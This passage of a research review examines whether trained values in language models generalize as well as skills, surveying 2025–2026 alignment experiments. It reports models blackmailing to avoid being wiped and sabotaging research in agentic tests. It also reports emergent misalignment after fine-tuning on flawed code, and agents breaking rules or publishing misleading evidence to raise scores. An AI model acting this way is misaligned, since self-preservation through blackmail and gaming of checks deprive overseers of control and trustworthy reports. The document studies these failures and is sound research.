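Studies of people can suggest where a model's norms might fail, but can't predict how often they will. The ratio of 0.67 for workplace skills reflects human memory, motivation and supervisors, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for a model. Findings that depend on the structure of the task are more likely to carry over than those that depend on human nature.

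To apply a norm in a new situation, a model must first notice that the norm is relevant. A model trained to refuse requests for "fraud" may not see that the same norm applies to a polite request to reallocate some staff hours. Wide reading could make that connection easier for a model than for a new accountant, but the model still has to make it without being told to.

Tests can also make the conduct of both people and models look better than it is. According to the Redwood Research essay, official descriptions of two Anthropic models would lead readers to expect very good alignment, but in practice the models often seemed misaligned. People behave better under assessment partly because they want to look good, whereas a model might do so simply because the assessments resemble its training.

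Combining principles with practice may help both people and AI models, though for partly different reasons. Ethics courses with role play had larger effects than those limited to discussion, and Anthropic has experimented with teaching models their written principles before training their conduct. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this kind of training with the way people think a problem through and then turn their conclusions into habits. But people have to remember a principle and find the will to apply it, while training changes a model's responses directly.

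Other findings carry over less well:

- **Self-interest.** A model has no salary to protect and no sister on commission. The nearest equivalent is a conflict between two things it has learned, such as finishing the task and staying within the rules. Studies of bribery can suggest how to test such conflicts but not how strong the pull will be.
- **Forgetting.** A stored model does not change if nobody uses it for two years. Later training is the greater danger. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training.
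- **Narrow experience.** The accountant's ethics course covered a few cases about concert tickets. Developers can train a model on millions of cases that vary in subject, setting and wording. But numbers alone don't help if all the cases share the same flaw. Armstrong and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels, and the coin was on the right in every one.
- **Individual differences.** Accountants who take the same course go on to behave differently, so one dishonest accountant says little about the rest. Copies of a model are nearly identical, and a request that gets one copy to falsify a report will probably work on the others.

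### What each side predicts

The two views make different predictions about experiments on language models, although neither side has committed itself to all of those in the table.

| Experiment | If capabilities generalize further | If values generalize at least as far |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a model a skill and a norm, then test both in less and less familiar settings | The norm's transfer ratio falls faster | The ratios fall together, or the skill's falls faster |
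| Ask the model what it should do, then give it the chance to do it | Its answers stay good while its conduct gets worse | Its conduct stays close to its answers |
| Repeat the tests with more capable models | The gap between skill and norm widens | The gap narrows, because better models understand the norm better |
| Let the model continue to learn in the new setting without human feedback | The skill improves and the norm does not | The norm holds without further correction |
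| Add a few training cases that separate the intended goal from a similar one | Conduct improves only in situations like those cases | Conduct improves more widely |

Experiments that measure only values can't show whether values or capabilities generalize further. For example, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about aligned behaviour had less effect the more the tests differed from the training, but a skill taught the same way might have weakened just as fast.

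Soares would not accept good results from today's models as evidence against him, because he expects scores on alignment tests to improve until the sharp left turn. He says he might change his mind if there were a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without such a turn. The Goodfire essay's argument is easier to test, because the self-correction it describes should already happen whenever a model works on a long task. If models corrected their values during such work as readily as they corrected their arithmetic, that would be strong evidence against the argument. Optimists whose case depends on human supervision could similarly dismiss bad behaviour by an unsupervised model, so researchers should state before each experiment how much supervision the model will have.

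## Experiments on how value training carries over in language models

In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested predictions like these by training language models to behave well or badly in one setting and then observing them in another. Most experiments measured conduct but not a comparable skill, so they are better evidence about what helps norms transfer than about whether norms transfer worse than skills.

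### The agentic misalignment evaluation

Many of these experiments use the agentic misalignment evaluation, a set of simulated workplace dilemmas that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. "Agentic" means that the model acts through tools, such as an email account, rather than only answering questions. In one dilemma, a model handles a fictional company's email and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can accept being wiped or threaten to expose the affair. Other dilemmas give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

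Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes chose blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour while training Claude to behave well, it might have done so while training Claude's abilities, or the training in good conduct might have left a gap. They favour the third explanation. Almost all of the training in good conduct consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, so Claude had practised refusing in chat but not while running an email account. Developers do train models to use tools, so the ethical norm had to transfer further from its training than the skill of using tools did.

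Kutasov and colleagues think that when value training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Sonnet 4's good conduct seems to have been partly tied to the character it played in training.

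### Refusals and reasons

As a first remedy, the researchers generated thousands of dilemmas very similar to those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant avoided misconduct, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Although the training needed to transfer just to closely related situations, the average misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

Kutasov and colleagues then changed how they produced the transcripts by giving the assistant an extra instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this instruction before training the model on the transcripts.

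The assistant refused in both sets of transcripts, but the new refusals contained much more ethical reasoning. In one of the original transcripts, an assistant that assesses damaged fishing boats briefly explains that it won't sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. In one of the new ones, an assistant says that changing performance data would be falsifying records, objects to being judged unfairly, and decides to raise this through proper channels. Training on the best version of the new transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%.

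The next dataset was less like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant only has to answer well. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval. The assistant suggests ways to speed up approval and says that the company's operations teams and executives should be involved in choosing the threshold.

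The table compares the datasets. Their size is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, ordinary refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, refusals with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
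| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice set matched the largest test-like set with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment of conduct. Training on ordinary refusals in test-like dilemmas did not reduce misconduct on held-out audits, so it made the test less useful for detecting the remaining misconduct.

Giving advice prepared a model to act, which is surprising because ethics courses based on discussing cases improved people's judgment much less than those with role play. But the advice set also differed from the others in how Anthropic made it. Claude wrote a scenario based on part of its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave, and then improved the scenario's wording. It drafted an answer, which another copy of Claude rewrote to fit the constitution more closely. When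 Kutasov and colleagues skipped improving the scenarios, misconduct was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. When they skipped rewriting the answers, it was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Thoughtful answers mattered far more than whether the assistant was giving advice or facing the dilemma itself. Anthropic apparently made the test-like set without this rewriting step, so a test-like set with equally good answers might have done as well or better.

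The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of reasons from the effect of actions. The extra instruction called for honesty and deference to people as well as careful thought, and the rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the explanation. To separate them, researchers would need pairs of transcripts with identical decisions, one with the explanation and one with an equally long passage about something else.

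A transfer ratio also cannot be calculated for the advice set, because Kutasov and colleagues do not report how much the model's advice improved, which would be the denominator. If Claude Sonnet 4 already gave good advice before the training, the training may have taught it to apply norms it already had, which would be closer to connecting two situations than to learning a new norm.

### Teaching the principle before the examples

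Examples of good conduct often fit more than one principle, just as "get the coin" and "go to the right" both fitted the training levels in CoinRun. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* using preferences about cheese. They wrote two model specs, which are documents describing how a model should behave. Both included the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one attributed them to a liking for affordable things and the other to a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, each on synthetic documents about a different spec. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

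The first copy then preferred affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second became more likely to endorse pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. The cheese conversations therefore helped each model apply a value to distant subjects, while the documents determined which value. This is far transfer in subject matter, although the models did not have to give anything up to express these preferences.

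Li and colleagues then used the same method on the agentic misalignment evaluation, in which a model must accept being replaced in order to behave well. They wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. In it, they explained how fear of termination can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models first on documents about the spec, then on short conversations in which an assistant followed it.

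| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The second row is a strong baseline, because those conversations already showed the model reasoning its way to the right answer. The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5 and a smaller one for Qwen3. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same misconduct rate. But with up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, and its misconduct rate approached zero either way. A harder test would be needed to show whether the documents still helped.

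The spec also covered the same temptations as the test. The models had to apply what they had learned from documents and short conversations to a long task with tools, but they did not face an unfamiliar ethical question. Similarly, if the accountant's course had covered relatives who bid for contracts, only the hospital setting would be new.

### Rules, more rules or reasons

Li and colleagues tested whether a spec works better when it explains its rules. A longer spec might help simply because it covers more cases, so they compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third broke them into many narrower subrules. The second and third were equally long, and all the models trained on the same amount of text.

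Both longer specs reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. The advantage of reasons was clearest for "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify causing harm. An accountant does something similar by citing the hospital's privacy policy to avoid mentioning a sister's bid. For Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

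These results support explaining rules, but they don't show that a model can do without rules, since all three specs contained the same five. They also fit the human evidence only loosely. Katsarov and colleagues suggested that people may resist conclusions they did not reach themselves, which probably doesn't apply to models. A better explanation for models is that a reason rules out some readings of a rule that its wording alone would allow.

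### Documents and stories about well-behaved AI

Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably. Some stories describe a character setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism, and many are about ordinary difficult conversations. None of them targeted the blackmail dilemma. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

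Kutasov and colleagues worried that models might memorize the constitution without adopting it. They found that models which recalled its contents better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. But these models had trained on different amounts and kinds of text, so more training could have improved all three without one causing another. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, much like a person who can describe a company's values accurately but speaks of them as someone else's. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later released model.

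OpenAI had much less success with documents. It trained three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini: one on 230,000 documents about AI making good choices, one on the same number about AI making bad choices, and one on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked as expected. On most chat tests, the version trained on "bad" documents did about as well as the one trained on "good" documents, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On agentic tests, the three versions had similar average scores.

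One interpretation is that the documents mostly made AI conduct more prominent to the model, however the stories ended, like an ethics course that helps people notice dilemmas without changing how they respond. The blackmail test was one exception, since the model trained on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples.

Several differences could explain why Anthropic's documents worked better. They discussed a detailed set of principles, whereas OpenAI's described fictional AI systems choosing between two actions. OpenAI also deliberately left out any later training in good conduct. Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor conversations alone worked nearly as well as both together, so documents may help little until a model has had some practice applying them.

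### Unused tools and later training

A small change can also make the training less narrow. Anthropic's reinforcement learning included conversations in which a user made a harmful request, usually with little or no background. Kutasov and colleagues kept the requests the same but added descriptions of tools, along with longer and more varied instructions about the assistant's role. The tools were never useful for the request, but models improved somewhat faster on the agentic dilemmas when some of their training conversations included these additions.

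Adding the tools probably helped for the same reason that moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels did. If every refusal in training occurs without tools, a model can learn to refuse only when there are no tools. But the instructions changed at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much the tools contributed.

Trained norms also have to last through later training. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had already trained on constitutional documents. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. A harder test would reward success on tasks where cheating helps, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat there.

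The researchers list other limits too. The dilemmas cover only a few kinds of misconduct, so a score of 0% does not guarantee safety elsewhere. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and other companies might get different results with their own models and training methods. They also can't fully explain why some of the methods work.

### Which values spread to which

Most of these experiments taught several values at once. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on the others. They extracted 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as not telling white lies, and had enough data to train four models on 49 of them using two methods. One method used pairs of answers in which one followed the value more closely, and the other used only examples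 of good answers.

To test the results, they generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be the original model's average score for following a value, from 0 to 1, and a′ its score after training on another value. The generalization score is:

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises or stays the same

G = (a′ − a) / a if the score falls

Suppose a model avoids white lies in 60% of the relevant scenarios. After training on a different value, such as giving frank feedback, it avoids them in 80%. Then G = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, because the training removed half of the failures. If the rate had fallen to 45%, G would be (0.45 − 0.6) / 0.6 = −0.25. A score of −1 means that, after training, the model never follows the value being measured.

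G largely solves the earlier problem of unequal starting points because it measures improvement relative to how much was possible. But it isn't a transfer ratio, because it doesn't divide by the gain on the trained value.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict G before training. They first measured how similar the written descriptions of two values were, but this similarity had a correlation of only 0.05 with G, so it was almost useless for predicting which values would spread to each other. They got much better results by comparing the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text, between answers that followed each value and answers that violated it. The best of these methods had a correlation of 0.45 with G, which makes it useful for rough predictions, but this correlation doesn't show how large the spread was.

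The result is relevant to how near and far transfer are defined. Researchers usually judge the distance between two tasks by reading descriptions of them. For a model's values, such judgments may be mostly wrong, but researchers can calculate a measure of distance from the model's activations before training.

Because every scenario in the test sets two values against each other, a model that follows one more often usually follows the other less. The test can therefore show which values rise together and which others decline as a result, but it is poorly suited to showing whether training on one value improves conduct in general.

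### How bad conduct spreads

Training a language model to do one thing wrong can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their key control, in which most of the broad misconduct disappeared when the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned from the implied purpose of the code as well as from its flaws.

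*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) also found that models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance or other subjects misbehaved in unrelated situations. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misconduct than absurd advice, and correct advice on the same subjects caused none. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect.

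Wang and colleagues traced much of the change to a component of the model's activations that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. On this view, a model already has some representation of malicious characters from its training text, and narrow training makes it more likely to act like one.

The effect varies widely, however. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct. They excluded questions on the subject of the training, so bad medical advice from a model trained to give it did not count. Their score for increased misconduct has the same form as Liu and colleagues' G. Averaged over the datasets, it ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another. Nearly all the datasets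 had a matching version with good answers to the same prompts, and training on these versions caused almost no misconduct.

Model size did not explain the differences. The most affected model also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misconduct may have been due to reduced ability. The least affected model has an unusual design, which may be why the training method had little effect on it.

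Bad conduct learned in training also weakens as prompts get further from the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured this distance for 822 test prompts, using the model's activations from before the harmful training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73. This figure makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single prompts, because it comes from the averages of groups of up to 20 prompts and from each model's best-performing layer. But the pattern also appeared in many other layers.

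The form of the training data mattered too. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, cut the rate of misconduct on the standard questions by about half on average. The standard questions resemble requests for advice, which may explain why turning advice into code reduced misconduct, but not why turning insecure code into advice also did.

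They conclude that emergent misalignment is an ordinary case of generalization rather than a complete switch to an evil character. When they simply instructed models to be evil, the misconduct did not consistently decline with distance. This is good evidence against a complete switch, though a toxic persona could still be part of the mechanism if some prompts activate it more than others.

### Does good conduct spread as readily?

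The matching good datasets in these experiments can't show whether trained ethical behaviour transfers to new situations. They were only meant to show that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't cause misconduct, and a model that already rarely suggests robbing banks has little room to improve.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, ran a more direct test at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with training on health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution about risks. They then compared this model with one that had the same amount of training but none of these conversations. The model trained on health conversations did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and averaged 11.3 percentage points higher across all 19. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically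 significant, and it did significantly worse on one test.

The last column of the table applies Liu and colleagues' formula to four of the results, treating the comparison model as the starting point.

| Test unrelated to health | Comparison model | Health-trained model | Share of remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% | 0.23 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behaviour | 94.0% | 98.3% | 0.72 |
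| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% | 0.31 |
| Avoiding deception in its written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% | 0.17 |

The first difference could easily be due to chance. The others are well within or above the range that Domingues and colleagues found for bad conduct. This is evidence against the view that only bad conduct spreads, but it doesn't prove that good conduct spreads equally well, because the models, tests and amounts of training all differed.

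Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several other explanations, mainly with a model trained on conversations from 12 subject areas. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, so the improvement came from rewarding good conduct rather than from the subject of the conversations. Some of the improvement could have come from refusing more often, since refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the tests of conduct. They also rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations, where most refusals are unhelpful. But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

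This broader model also allows a rough transfer ratio. Its score on new examples of the trained traits rose by 20.1 points, from 40.6% to 60.7%, and its average score on 53 independent tests rose by 9.1 points:

T = 9.1 / 20.1 ≈ 0.45

On 16 of those tests, which drew on data from real use of OpenAI's products, the average gain was only 3.6 points, giving a T of about 0.18. This may be because models behave better when a prompt looks like a test, but these 16 tests may also have left less room for improvement. Both ratios average results from tests with different scales, so they are much less reliable than a ratio from one test given in two settings.

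Good conduct may still be easier to undo than to instil. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that models which had read many extra documents about well-behaved AI were susceptible to emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model that had been rewarded for good conduct to give bad medical advice, and its score on the general misalignment test fell by only 8 points, compared with 36 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. But the smaller drop could be due either to rewarding good conduct or to having much more training of any kind.

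Wang and colleagues found that bad conduct can also be easy to undo. About 200 good examples restored a model trained on insecure code. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training, and found that most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers in the training data. A model that has learned to give short answers may have less opportunity to say something harmful.

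The available results therefore don't show a clear difference in how readily good and bad conduct spread. A fair comparison would start with a model whose conduct is mediocre, so it has as much room to improve as to get worse. Researchers would then train one copy on good examples and another on the same number of bad ones, all on one subject and with answers of equal length, and test both copies on the same unfamiliar subjects.

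### The missing skill

Even a perfect experiment of that kind would compare one type of conduct with another rather than with a skill. Hardly any of these studies also taught a skill in the same way. Several tested abilities such as science or coding, but only to check that value training had not damaged them.

Jagadeesh and colleagues' broader model unexpectedly improved by 4.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 points on a software engineering test, although the added conversations were meant to teach good conduct. Habits such as admitting uncertainty and checking facts may help with both conduct and these tests. Greater competence may also explain part of the improvement in conduct, but it can't easily explain the results on the impossible coding tasks, because no amount of skill would let a model pass them honestly.

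The closest thing to a direct comparison is between knowing the constitution and acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved models' recall of the constitution but not their answers to open questions about values, and they don't know why. But recalling a document is knowledge rather than skill, and the comparison doesn't measure how far either carried over to a new setting.

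The advice experiment would be fairly easy to extend. Researchers could train one copy of a model on conversations in which an assistant advises accountants about ethical dilemmas, and another on conversations in which it advises them about reconciling grant accounts. The two sets would match in size, kind of explanation and rewriting step. Each copy would then use tools to reconcile a hospital's accounts itself, and could hide an overspend by charging it to the wrong grant. Researchers would compare the improvement in each copy's work with the improvement in its advice, which would give one transfer ratio for the norm and another for the skill.

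Researchers could also repeat the experiment without the explanations. If the skill then transferred as badly as the norm, explanations would be a better way to teach a model anything. If only the norm transferred worse, that would be evidence that norms depend on reasons in a way that skills do not.

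## Skill and safe conduct compared when AI models meet unfamiliar tasks

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to do a job and another to do the same job safely, then gave both new tasks. This experiment, which they ran in several settings, is the closest so far to a direct comparison of how well skill and safe conduct transfer. They also proved a theorem about why safe conduct might be harder to transfer.

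### Copying a safe teacher and an unsafe one

In the most realistic setting, an agent updated customer records for a sales team. The teacher, OpenAI's large model GPT-5.2, completed tasks such as creating an account with a given name, phone number and state. Unlike the unsafe version of the teacher, the safe version also had to follow seven rules. For example, it had to warn the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number that did not have ten digits.

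Slutzky and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a small Llama model to imitate one teacher or the other. They trained each student on 24 tasks, then tested it on new examples of those tasks and on six tasks it had not been trained on. They measured error as the percentage of steps at which the student's action differed in any way from the teacher's.

In another setting, a neural network flew a simulated four-rotor drone to a target. The unsafe teacher accounted only for the target. One safe teacher also avoided 25 forbidden cubes of airspace, and another allowed for gusts with a force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight.

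| Setting and teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records, unsafe | 15.77% | 16.93% |
| Customer records, safe | 16.48% | 25.94% |
| Quadcopter, unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter, avoiding forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter, preparing for gusts | 0.71 | 194.16 |

The quadcopter errors are squared differences between the student's and the teacher's actions, relative to the size of the teacher's actions and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 144.69 therefore means the student's actions were typically off by about 12%, compared with 5% for an error of 24.81. Slutzky and colleagues do not report how often the drone entered a forbidden cube.

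In the customer-records setting, the students copied both teachers about equally well on the trained tasks. On new tasks, the error rose by 9.5 points with the safe teacher but only 1.2 points with the unsafe one. If an untrained Llama model would match none of the teacher's actions, the transfer ratios are:

Safe: T = (100 − 25.94) / (100 − 16.48) ≈ 0.89

Unsafe: T = (100 − 16.93) / (100 − 15.77) ≈ 0.99

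The first ratio probably overstates how well safe conduct transferred, because most of the steps in the safe job were form-filling. The safe teacher's demonstrations had 2,673 steps and the unsafe teacher's had 2,349, so warnings may account for about 12% of the safe steps. If both students were equally good at form-filling, the safe teacher's student got about 22% of the warnings wrong on trained tasks and about 91% wrong on new ones, which gives a transfer ratio of about 0.1.

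That estimate is rough. Some errors may have been needless warnings during ordinary steps. The scoring also counts a sensible warning as an error if its wording differs from the teacher's. Such differences are more likely on a new task, where the student can't repeat a familiar sentence.

### Why the right action may be harder to predict

Slutzky and colleagues explain the gap with the Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast the right action can change as the task changes. For the function f(x) = 3x, the constant is 3, because the output changes three times as much as the input. With this constant, if a new task differs by 0.1 from the nearest training task, reusing that task's answer could give an error of up to 0.3, compared with up to 3 if the constant were 30. A larger constant generally makes it harder to learn from a limited set of tasks.

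The theorem concerns a simple kind of control problem, such as a heating system that tries to keep several rooms at the right temperature. The temperature errors change from one moment to the next according to:

next errors = A × (current errors) + B × (heater settings) + D × (disturbances)

The task is a matrix Q, which sets how much an error in each room matters, and a matrix R sets the cost of heating. For each task, K_unsafe(Q) is the best way to turn temperature errors into heater settings when the disturbances are random. K_safe(Q) is the best way when the disturbances take the worst possible form, within a limit on their total size. The Lipschitz constant of either one is:

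Lip(K) = the largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ over all pairs of tasks

The theorem states that:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ [α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))] × Lip(K_unsafe)

Here ‖A‖ is the largest share of a temperature error that can remain after one step without heating, ‖B‖ is how strongly the heaters can act, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is larger when heating is cheaper. The factor α lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 if errors last longest where heating is strongest and cheapest. The theorem has three conditions:

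1. Errors fade quickly enough by themselves: ‖A‖ < 1 / (1 + √2 × (1 + ‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)).
2. A, B and D are symmetric, and the order in which they and R are multiplied makes no difference. The problem then splits into separate one-dimensional problems, roughly as if each room had its own heater and no heat passed through the walls.
3. In at least one of the one-dimensional problems that determine α, errors last beyond a single step and disturbances have some effect.

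In some of their simulations, Slutzky and colleagues set ‖B‖ to 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ to 1 and α to 0.9. With ‖A‖ at 0.05, the factor in square brackets is 0.729 / 0.15, or about 4.9, so the right safe action can change at least 4.9 times as fast as the right unsafe action. With ‖A‖ at 0.3, the factor is only 0.81, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any gap.

The factor can grow without limit, but only because the unsafe problem becomes easier. The proof combines a lower bound on the safe constant with an upper bound on the unsafe one, and only the upper bound shrinks as ‖A‖ approaches zero. When ‖A‖ is near zero, temperature errors vanish by themselves, so an ordinary controller has little to do whichever rooms matter most.

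The simulations support the general claim more strongly than the theorem does. The safe constant was consistently larger, including across 90 random systems that did not have to meet the conditions. When a neural network learned to imitate the two controllers in a ten-dimensional system, its error on new tasks was 4,018 with the safe teacher and 34 with the unsafe one, on the same scale as the quadcopter errors.

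### A norm or a harder skill?

A norm has to hold even when a model would be rewarded for breaking it, but training rewarded these student models only for copying the teacher. A missing warning therefore suggests that the student failed to recognise that one was needed, rather than that it prioritised something else.

The quadcopter results are even harder to interpret as a failure of norms, because even a pilot with excellent values would have trouble avoiding the forbidden cubes without a map. The student received the drone's position and movement and the target's location, but no map of the cubes. It had to infer where they were from the teacher's flights, and a flight to a new target could pass near a cube that none of those flights had revealed.

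The Llama student likewise had to work out the seven rules from examples, because Slutzky and colleagues left them out of its training prompts. Following some of the rules takes care as well as good intentions. For example, the model has to count the digits in a phone number or notice that a task is due before it starts. A model that misses such a detail is like the accountant who believes that false reports are wrong but doesn't realize that moving staff hours makes a report false.

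A control experiment could show whether the rules were hard to carry over because they concerned safety. The original customer-records test included arbitrary rules, such as filling in a job title before a first name. Slutzky and colleagues replaced the whole set because breaking most of its rules would harm nobody, but that makes the arbitrary rules a useful comparison. If a student carried over seven arbitrary rules as badly as seven safety rules, the difficulty would come from having extra conditions to learn.

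The theorem also applies better to some norms than to others. A norm that requires the same action in every task, such as never revealing a password, has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Whether an accountant may charge certain hours to a grant depends on the terms of that grant, so the right action can change sharply between two similar requests. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect poor transfer for both norms and skills that depend on details.

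### When breaking the rules pays

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) describes a better test of a norm because its agents had an incentive to break the rules. They could complete every task within the rules, but at least one way of breaking them earned more than any permitted approach. Safe conduct carried over well in this experiment.

In one kind of task, an agent completes computing jobs and may make a limited number of requests to an outside service. An agent that exceeds the limit finishes more work. In another kind of task, the agent repairs software and publishes evidence that the repair works. It can score higher by publishing misleading evidence than by repairing the software.

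Shen trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning. One kind of training rewarded only the task score. The other subtracted a penalty of 1 if the agent had broken a rule at any point, even if it later corrected the problem. Let V_s be the highest possible score with a violation and V_c the highest without one. The best strategy is to obey whenever:

penalty > V_s − V_c

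For example, if breaking the rules can earn 0.9 and obeying them at most 0.6, any penalty above 0.3 makes obeying the better choice.

When training rewarded only the score, the models completed more real work on the computing jobs, whether or not the extra requests were allowed, but they also broke rules to raise their score far more often. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, the model broke rules in ways that raised its score in 97.9% of attempts at one kind of task after 128 rounds of training. On the software tasks, the reported scores approached the maximum while the models did less actual repair.

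Shen tested transfer by giving 32 new tasks to models trained on resource limits. The new tasks instead had rules about evidence and approvals, and these rules could change during the work. For instance, a reply to an approval request might change what evidence the agent needed before publishing.

| Training on resource tasks | Real work completed on the new tasks | Completed without breaking a rule |
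|---|---|---|
| Task score only | All | 53.1% |
| Task score with a penalty for violations | All | 89.1% |

The penalty removed about 77% of the failures to finish safely, although it had only been applied to other kinds of violation. The models still finished all the work and adapted when Shen gave them permission to do more, so they had not simply become more cautious.

The main difference from the customer-records experiment is that the instructions for Shen's agents stated each requirement. The agents mostly had to put these requirements ahead of a higher score, whereas the Llama student had to discover what its requirements were. The training also differed, with Shen's models learning by trial and error and the Llama student by copying. The two experiments suggest that a model can more easily learn a general tendency to follow stated rules than infer unstated ones for a new task.

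Shen's result doesn't show that the norm transferred as well as the skill. Both models completed all the work on the new tasks, so the test was too easy to reveal any loss of skill, but the safer model still failed to finish safely 10.9% of the time. The comparison model's training encouraged shortcuts, so some of the 36-point difference may reflect shortcuts learned in training rather than the safer model's improvement on the original Qwen model. The training environment also detected every violation automatically, which few workplaces can do.

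Other recent studies also suggest that safe conduct and skill can improve together:

- *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trained agents to operate a computer. After training on ordinary tasks alone, they scored 49.0% on a test of such tasks. Adding demonstrations of how to handle risks and continue safely raised this to 53.2%. It also raised their success at avoiding attacks, but only from 6.7% to 13.0%. The agents needed examples of refusal to learn when to stop, since training on completing tasks never shows this.
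- *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents kept their safer conduct after further training in helpfulness, using 144 tasks with simulated tools. They kept 84% of the improvement. This is evidence that the conduct lasts, but not that it carries over to new kinds of task.
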